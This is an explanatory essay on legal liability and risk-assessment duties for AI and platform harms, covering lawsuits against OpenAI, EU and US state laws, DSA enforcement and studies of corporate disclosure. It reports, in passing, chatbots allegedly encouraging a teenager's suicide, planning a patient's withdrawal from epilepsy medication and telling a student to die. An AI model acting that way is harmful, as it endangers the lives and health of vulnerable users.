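By June 2026 OpenAI faced more than 20 lawsuits, including one by the state of Florida, which also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Matt and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son Adam to take his own life. OpenAI replied that any harm was due at least partly to Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three more suits that lawyers filed in October, over the death of a 15-year-old and two cases of alleged psychosis. Their claims include negligence, product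 liability and aiding suicide.

Whether Adam Raine's use was unforeseeable depends on what OpenAI knew before he died in April 2025. The next month, OpenAI admitted that use for personal advice had grown. This suggests that the trend was visible in its data before his death, but doesn't show who had seen it.

Another suit shows how plaintiffs can argue that the burden of a precaution, Hand's B, was small. The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her medication over 25 days and that she died as a result. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that the complaint compares OpenAI's rule against reproducing copyrighted text, which users can't override, with its weaker guidance on medical advice. The parents argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the safeguard their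 daughter needed.

B also includes the value of the answers that a stricter rule would block. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week, and many of them presumably get useful information. Banning all medical answers would lose a great deal of that value, whereas refusing to write personal schedules for stopping prescription drugs would lose very little. The allegations remain unproven. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that Wan had used a model it has since discontinued.

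### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, victims will have to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was negligent. The directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. If the technology makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, a judge can presume it once the victim has shown that it is likely. People who give away open-source software outside any business are exempt, so the directive might not help people harmed by a hobbyist's open-source chatbot.

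Makers have a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made it impossible to discover the defect. This resembles Type 3 ("worse than expected") but is much narrower, because Type 3 depends on what the makers expected. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted similar wording in the old directive to mean the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the particular company knew. If the makers of an email assistant had never heard of a published method for detecting its effect on users' anxiety, the harm would surprise them, but they would still be liable for any resulting illness.

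If a product stays under its maker's control after the sale, the directive's defence applies only if the defect remained undiscoverable throughout that time. A company that updates its chatbot every month can't rely only on what scientists knew at the launch, because a harm that was unexpected then may have become foreseeable while the product was in use.

EU countries have until the same day, 9 December 2026, to write the directive into national law. Germany's justice ministry published a draft bill in September 2025. Victims generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline they depend on the old law. Judges there must read that law in line with the new directive as far as they can. National laws may also differ on the defence. Finland and Luxembourg did not allow it under the old directive, and the new one lets countries keep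 such rules. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on negligence claims over AI in 2025, so those claims still depend on each country's law.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. Only individuals can claim compensation. Someone made ill by a chatbot may receive it, but nobody can claim under the directive for a chatbot making an election less honest.

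### Why private suits do little for a damaged democracy

American law has a similar gap, and the first reason is standing, the right to bring a case. A plaintiff in federal court needs a concrete injury of her own, as Kaley had. A voter who complains that a feed has made political debate less truthful shares that complaint with every other citizen, so a judge would probably dismiss her case without considering whether she was right.

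Causation is also hard to prove. Suppose 20% of a country's 20 million voters believe a false story, and a chatbot raises the share to 25%. Of the five million voters who now believe the story, one million do so because of the chatbot. Without more evidence about a particular believer, the chance that the chatbot caused that person's belief is only one in five. A court that asks whether the chatbot more likely than not caused the belief would therefore have to answer no for each of the five million.

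The problem is worse when many systems contribute to the harm. In 1980 California's highest court let a woman sue several makers of a drug her mother had taken, for damages in proportion to their market shares, because she couldn't tell whose pills had injured her. Market share was a fair measure of each maker's responsibility because the pills were all alike, but it would be a poor measure for different feeds and chatbots that do harm only in combination.

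The type of loss can also make it hard to sue. In the earlier example of a feed that damaged public debate, the loss was $60 million a year but only $1.50 per adult, too little for anyone to hire a lawyer. A class action could combine the claims, but courts generally don't recognise such a loss. A school district can sue more easily because it can count what it spends on counsellors. Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok paid a combined $27 million to settle the claim of one rural district in Kentucky.

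Protection for speech may be the hardest obstacle to remove, because it exists partly to protect democracy. The US Supreme Court held in 2012 that even a deliberate lie can be protected speech, and in 2024 a majority said a platform's choices about which posts to show can be protected too. Kaley's lawyers avoided the issue by attacking infinite scroll and autoplay, which work the same way whatever the posts contain. But someone who claims a feed damaged public debate has to object to which posts people saw. If judges could award damages for that, a government could use the same power against its critics.

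Governments can avoid the first three obstacles more easily than individuals can. The public nuisance claim that New Mexico won is meant for harms that everyone shares, and more than 40 states have filed such claims against social media companies. But public nuisance law has traditionally protected things like clean air and open roads, and courts disagree about how far to extend it. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million nuisance award against an opioid maker. A claim about political debate would extend the law much further and would still face First Amendment objections.

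Courts can penalise deception without proof of a loss. In September a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled the state's residents about privacy on Facebook. The case arose from Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that used data from up to 87 million profiles to target political advertisements in 2016. CBS News' *Jury finds Facebook liable of deceiving users in Cambridge Analytica case* and The Indian Express' *Meta misled users about Facebook data practices, New Mexico jury finds* both quote Meta's defence that the First Amendment protects how it manages its platforms. The jury counted more than 43 million violations, partly by counting each of several statements once for every resident. In October a judge set the penalty at $25 billion.

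The $25 billion penalty against Meta comes to about $580 per violation. The state could have asked for up to $5,000 per violation, and Meta's lawyers argued for no more than $3.4 billion in total, or about $80 per violation. None of these figures included an estimate of damage to the 2016 election. Boston 25 News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* quotes Meta's lawyer as saying that the jury had not found that any New Mexican saw the statements or was harmed by them. If the penalty survives Meta's promised appeal, the money will go to the state's schools.

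## Duties to look for harm in advance

Lawsuits come after the harm, and few can address damage to a democracy. Several newer laws require makers to look for harm beforehand, write down what they find, and show it to a regulator or the public.

Under such a duty, makers can use surprise as an excuse only if they looked properly for harm and found none. Suppose the law had required the makers of the Cynical Email Helper to check every year how the software affected its users' mental health. If they skipped the check, the harm might surprise them, and it would still count as worse than expected in Critch and Russell's tree, but they would have no excuse for not knowing. If they ran the check, learned that users were becoming anxious and changed nothing, the harm would be an accepted side effect from the date of the report.

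The duty also gives companies less reason to avoid finding out about harms, because a regulator can penalise a company for a missing report without proving what the report would have shown.

### Critch and Russell's proposals

Critch and Russell think governments will eventually have to regulate algorithms that interact with people, as they now regulate food and drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration classifies and tests products, and pharmacies have to keep legible records. Algorithms are harder to classify than pills, but a standard type of diagram, like those engineers already use for IT systems, could show how a program's parts fit together and where people interact with it. An inspector could see from the diagram that the email helper gives users private reasons for its suggestions and learns from which suggestions they send. That would be enough to make the inspector ask what kind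 of reasons work best.

Companies with many users would also keep records of how their products affect people's well-being, and outsiders would audit those records. Such audits require systems that people can understand, unlike X-corp's.

For diffuse harms, Critch and Russell suggest that companies file auditable reports on the computing and communications resources they use, as they already do for money and controlled substances. One or more institutions would combine these reports to monitor how systems interact around the world and check that people could still shut down or redirect automated industries. An overseer would learn little about the forty financial chatbots from their computing use alone, since each could run on a modest server, and would also need to know what advice they gave.

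Critch and Russell warn that a rule adopted in only a few places may push harmful algorithms elsewhere instead of stopping them. Something similar happened when Taiwan made Meta verify its advertisers and some of the scam ads moved to other countries.

### What the laws require

The main laws so far are two from the EU and three from US states. None of them requires companies to get a regulator's approval before a release, as drug makers must.

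| Law | Who must assess what | Who sees the result | Penalty for failure | Does it cover harm to democracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU: risks from their design and use | The European Commission, outside auditors and, with some parts removed, the public | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Yes, including elections and public debate |
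| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models: large-scale risks to health, safety, rights and society | The Commission's AI Office, with summaries for the public in some cases | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, mostly through manipulation |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million: catastrophic risks | The state's emergency office, with summaries for the public | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
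| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers and risks | A new office in the state's financial regulator, with summaries for the public | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same developers and risks, with annual audits from 2028 | Auditors and the state, with summaries for the public | Civil penalties | No |

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has the widest scope. Under Articles 34 and 35, as Rijo explains in *Explaining systemic risk* (2026), the largest platforms must identify the risks that the design and use of their services create, assess how serious they are, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Article 34 lists illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and public debate, and harm to health, children and well-being. Platforms must repeat the assessment every year, and before they launch a feature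 likely to have a critical effect on these risks. Duties are lighter for services that are smaller and have less effect on society, according to the DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026).

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to do this. Companies that sign it must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of large numbers of people. A chatbot that misled voters could fall under manipulation. The slow decline of local newspapers fits none of the four, but signatories must also look for other risks.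 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

The American laws are much narrower. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The law would not cover the financial chatbot that brought down six banks, however much money people lost, because the chatbot only gave bad advice.

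New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and uses a very similar definition. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois adds regular audits, which California does not require. In all three states, a company whose chatbot damaged political debate could still say that these laws never required it to look for such damage.

### Enforcement so far

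Most of the evidence on how these duties work comes from the DSA, because the other laws are so new. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

By early December 2026, the Commission had made 20 preliminary findings that a company had broken the DSA but had fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. The fines were €550 million for AliExpress, €200 million for Temu and €120 million for X. Together, they total roughly a tenth of the maximum EU fine for Meta alone. Critics call the Commission hesitant. It replies that its decisions have to hold up in court, and that it wants better services rather than fines for their own sake.

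The EU fined X for poor transparency. X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users, and its advertisement archive was too unreliable for researchers to use properly (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). Temu's fine is more relevant here because the Commission imposed it for an inadequate risk assessment. In October the Commission accepted Temu's plan to correct some of the violations. Temu has four months to carry out the plan and must submit to an outside audit, according to Fakti.bg's *EC*.

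The Commission expects companies to do more than name a risk. Temu had labelled toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but did not prioritise them for physical checks, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta had listed scam ads in its annual reports, but the Commission said in December that the company had not adequately analysed the risk, according to *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026).

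In November 2026 the European Commission accused TikTok of using its "For You" feed to draw users into ever more videos about sadness, self-harm and body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments but, in the Commission's view, had not analysed them properly or set up suitable safeguards. If the Commission is right, TikTok can hardly claim that the problems it identified were unexpected, and they look more like side effects it accepted. The finding is preliminary, and TikTok can still contest it.

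The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose videos, give more weight to what users say they want, and test the feed regularly, according to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations*. These changes might well help someone trying to avoid videos about dieting. They would probably do less to reduce political hostility, since Milli and colleagues found that feeds based on users' stated preferences still contained many attacks on the users' political opponents.

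According to EUbusiness, the Commission used TikTok's own risk assessments and internal documents as evidence in an investigation of the company. Other companies may respond by writing blander assessments. Temu's fine gives them some reason not to, because it shows that a company can be fined for a poor assessment alone.

The duty to protect elections has led to less enforcement. The Commission opened a case about TikTok's handling of election risks in December 2024, after Romania annulled an election. Nearly two years later, it had not fined TikTok under the DSA.

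### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed on US stock exchanges have an older duty to tell investors about material risks, those a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements. In theory this duty should also cover harm to the public, since a company that hurts people may later face fines, lawsuits or lost customers.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested that theory using 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or used the AI systems involved. Two language models sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the 24 types of the MIT AI Risk Repository. For 1,901 of the incidents, the researchers had company filings from before and after the incident. They called an incident "missed" if the company disclosed that type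 of risk neither beforehand nor in its next filing.

Half of the incidents were missed, but the share depended heavily on the kind of harm.

| Kind of harm | Incidents | Missed overall | Missed in earlier years | Missed recently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 796 | 33% | 61% (2016–19) | 19% (2024–26) |
| Discrimination and toxic content that affect groups or society | 203 | 60% | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
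| Harm to information, democratic processes or the distribution of power | 169 | 98% | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |

Filings therefore covered the risk type of 67% of system failures but only 2% of the harms in the last row. For example, in November 2024 Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned of that type of risk in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet did not mention that type of risk in its filings before or afterwards.

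Allmendinger and colleagues found that 1% of the harms to information, democracy and power had been disclosed beforehand. When they shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents, 29% appeared to have been disclosed, so chance doesn't explain the low rate.

The most likely explanation is that these harms cost the companies little. Someone who suffers discrimination can complain, sue or switch to a competitor. When public debate gets worse, everyone is harmed but hardly anyone has a legal claim, so investors have little reason to care. Fraud fits too. In most fraud incidents, an outsider misused the company's system and the victims bore the loss, and 42% of fraud incidents were missed. But the study measured what companies disclosed, not what the harms cost them, so some companies may have hidden a real financial risk.

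The study has other limits. The databases depend on news coverage, which is skewed towards large companies in English-speaking countries. The study leaves out private companies, even though one of them, OpenAI, was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. The language models may have misread some passages, although the main model agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100 incidents. Matching by risk type also made it easier for companies to be counted as disclosing a risk, because a general sentence about a company's AI could be enough.

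One remedy is to make companies disclose harm to other people even when it costs investors nothing, an approach called double materiality. Another is to fine companies for such harm, which would make it matter to investors. The EU's Digital Services Act could have this effect for harm to European elections if the European Commission used it to fine companies.

### Whom experts hold responsible

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 272 specialists also rated how responsible seven kinds of actor are for dealing with each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). They were told to consider who ought to act, who has the skills and resources, and who contributes to the harm.

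Experts typically rated the responsibility of general-purpose model developers at 4 or 5 for nearly all of the 24 risks. They agreed most clearly on failures of AI systems and malicious use, where a developer can act before the danger spreads. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also received 4 or 5 for most risks. Members of the public affected by AI received only 2 or 3, although the experts rated them and AI users as the most vulnerable. Companies that supply computing power and data received fairly low ratings for both responsibility and vulnerability.

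One expert disagreed with placing so much responsibility on developers. The expert argued that if knife makers were responsible for stabbings, they would sell only blunt knives, and criminals would use clubs. The comparison is fair for a model that anyone can download and alter. It is weaker for a chatbot on a company's own servers because the company, unlike a knife maker, can see how people use its product and change it overnight.

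The study adds that some risks are beyond the control of any developer's safety team. Concentrated power and unemployment depend on how markets work, so these risks call for competition policy and protection for workers. Even if a country made AI companies test their models perfectly, one company could still end up running most of its economy.

In aviation and medicine, too, engineers and regulators have most of the responsibility for dangers that fall mostly on the public. Mandatory standards, enforcement and liability give them a reason to protect everyone else. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* concludes that AI needs similar rules, because a developer that slows down for safety bears the burden of doing so, while everyone shares the benefit.

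These ratings are partly moral judgements, so more data would not settle every disagreement. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. About 79% came from Europe or North America, and only nine worked for a leading AI company. People who study AI risks for a living may also be more willing than others to regulate them. The study did not cover which safeguards work, so although it supports giving developers and governments duties, it does not show which duties would help.

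### Does the paperwork make anyone safer?

There is good evidence that some companies treat an assessment as a form to fill in. In 845 of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied, the company had disclosed the type of risk both before and after the incident. It left the wording unchanged in 45% of these cases and made only general changes in another 44%. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of all the incidents. Earlier research on cybersecurity found that companies' warnings predicted later breaches less well after official guidance was issued in 2011, because companies began to include the warnings regardless of their actual exposure.

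The DSA's reports have a similar weakness. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) points out that the reports compare companies' work with the risks listed in the law and do not show whether users are safe.

Disclosure has sometimes reduced harm. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. After an independent audit published how much the error rates of AI companies' systems differed between groups of people, the companies reduced the gaps. Both disclosures gave outsiders figures, which are much easier to compare than paragraphs about possible risks. Requiring companies to publish how many users feel worse after a month, or what share of a chatbot's political claims are false, would therefore probably do more to reduce harm than requiring them to describe their concerns.

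### Small firms and friendly auditors

Assessments are also expensive. A $2 million assessment would take 0.4% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but 40% of the revenue of one that earns $5 million. Small firms might give up, leaving the market to large ones. This is a good reason for thresholds like those in the DSA and SB 53.

Thresholds have a drawback, because larger-than-expected harms often come from makers who thought they were too small to matter. The DSA handles this better than SB 53, since its strictest duties begin when a platform gains enough users, regardless of what its makers expected or earned. But neither law would cover the Indulging Advice Bot, because it is a free program that people use offline.

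Industry may also come to control the rules. Critch and Russell point to the oil and tobacco industries, which interfered with regulation for years. In the expert study, the researchers worry that competition will tempt AI developers to press governments for weaker rules, in which case developers and governments, the two groups with the most responsibility, would both fail. SB 53 is vulnerable to less obvious industry influence because each developer writes its own safety framework. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its promises, which gives companies a reason to keep those promises vague.

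Under the DSA, companies pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. Some are strict anyway. FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, after the site again refused to verify ages across its service. But the first rating had not persuaded Pornhub to change its policy, so audits also need a regulator to enforce their findings. The regulator could reduce the conflict of interest by choosing the auditors and charging the companies for them.

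### Harms that nobody can predict

No assessment will find everything. Suppose a company tests a chatbot on 1,000 people and none of them comes to serious harm. If the true rate of harm were 0.3%, there would be about a 5% chance of this result, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The company therefore can't confidently rule out a rate just below 0.3%, which would be nearly 1.5 million people among 500 million users.

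Drug regulators have the same problem, so they keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve a drug. A sensible duty to look for harm should also continue after launch, and should require companies to notice new harms quickly rather than predict them all. The DSA's yearly assessments seem to help with this. Scott and Jahangir report that most companies treated AI as an emerging threat in 2025, but considered generative AI across all kinds of harm in 2026. Google, for example, added the risks of people using AI to think about suicide and forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots.

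Separate assessments by each company are not enough to deal with diffuse harms. The DSA requires regulators to publish a yearly report on the most prominent and recurring risks across platforms, which is a small step towards the global oversight that Critch and Russell want. If a regulator had collected assessments from all forty makers of financial chatbots, it could have noticed that the chatbots were about to give the same advice to customers of the same small banks.
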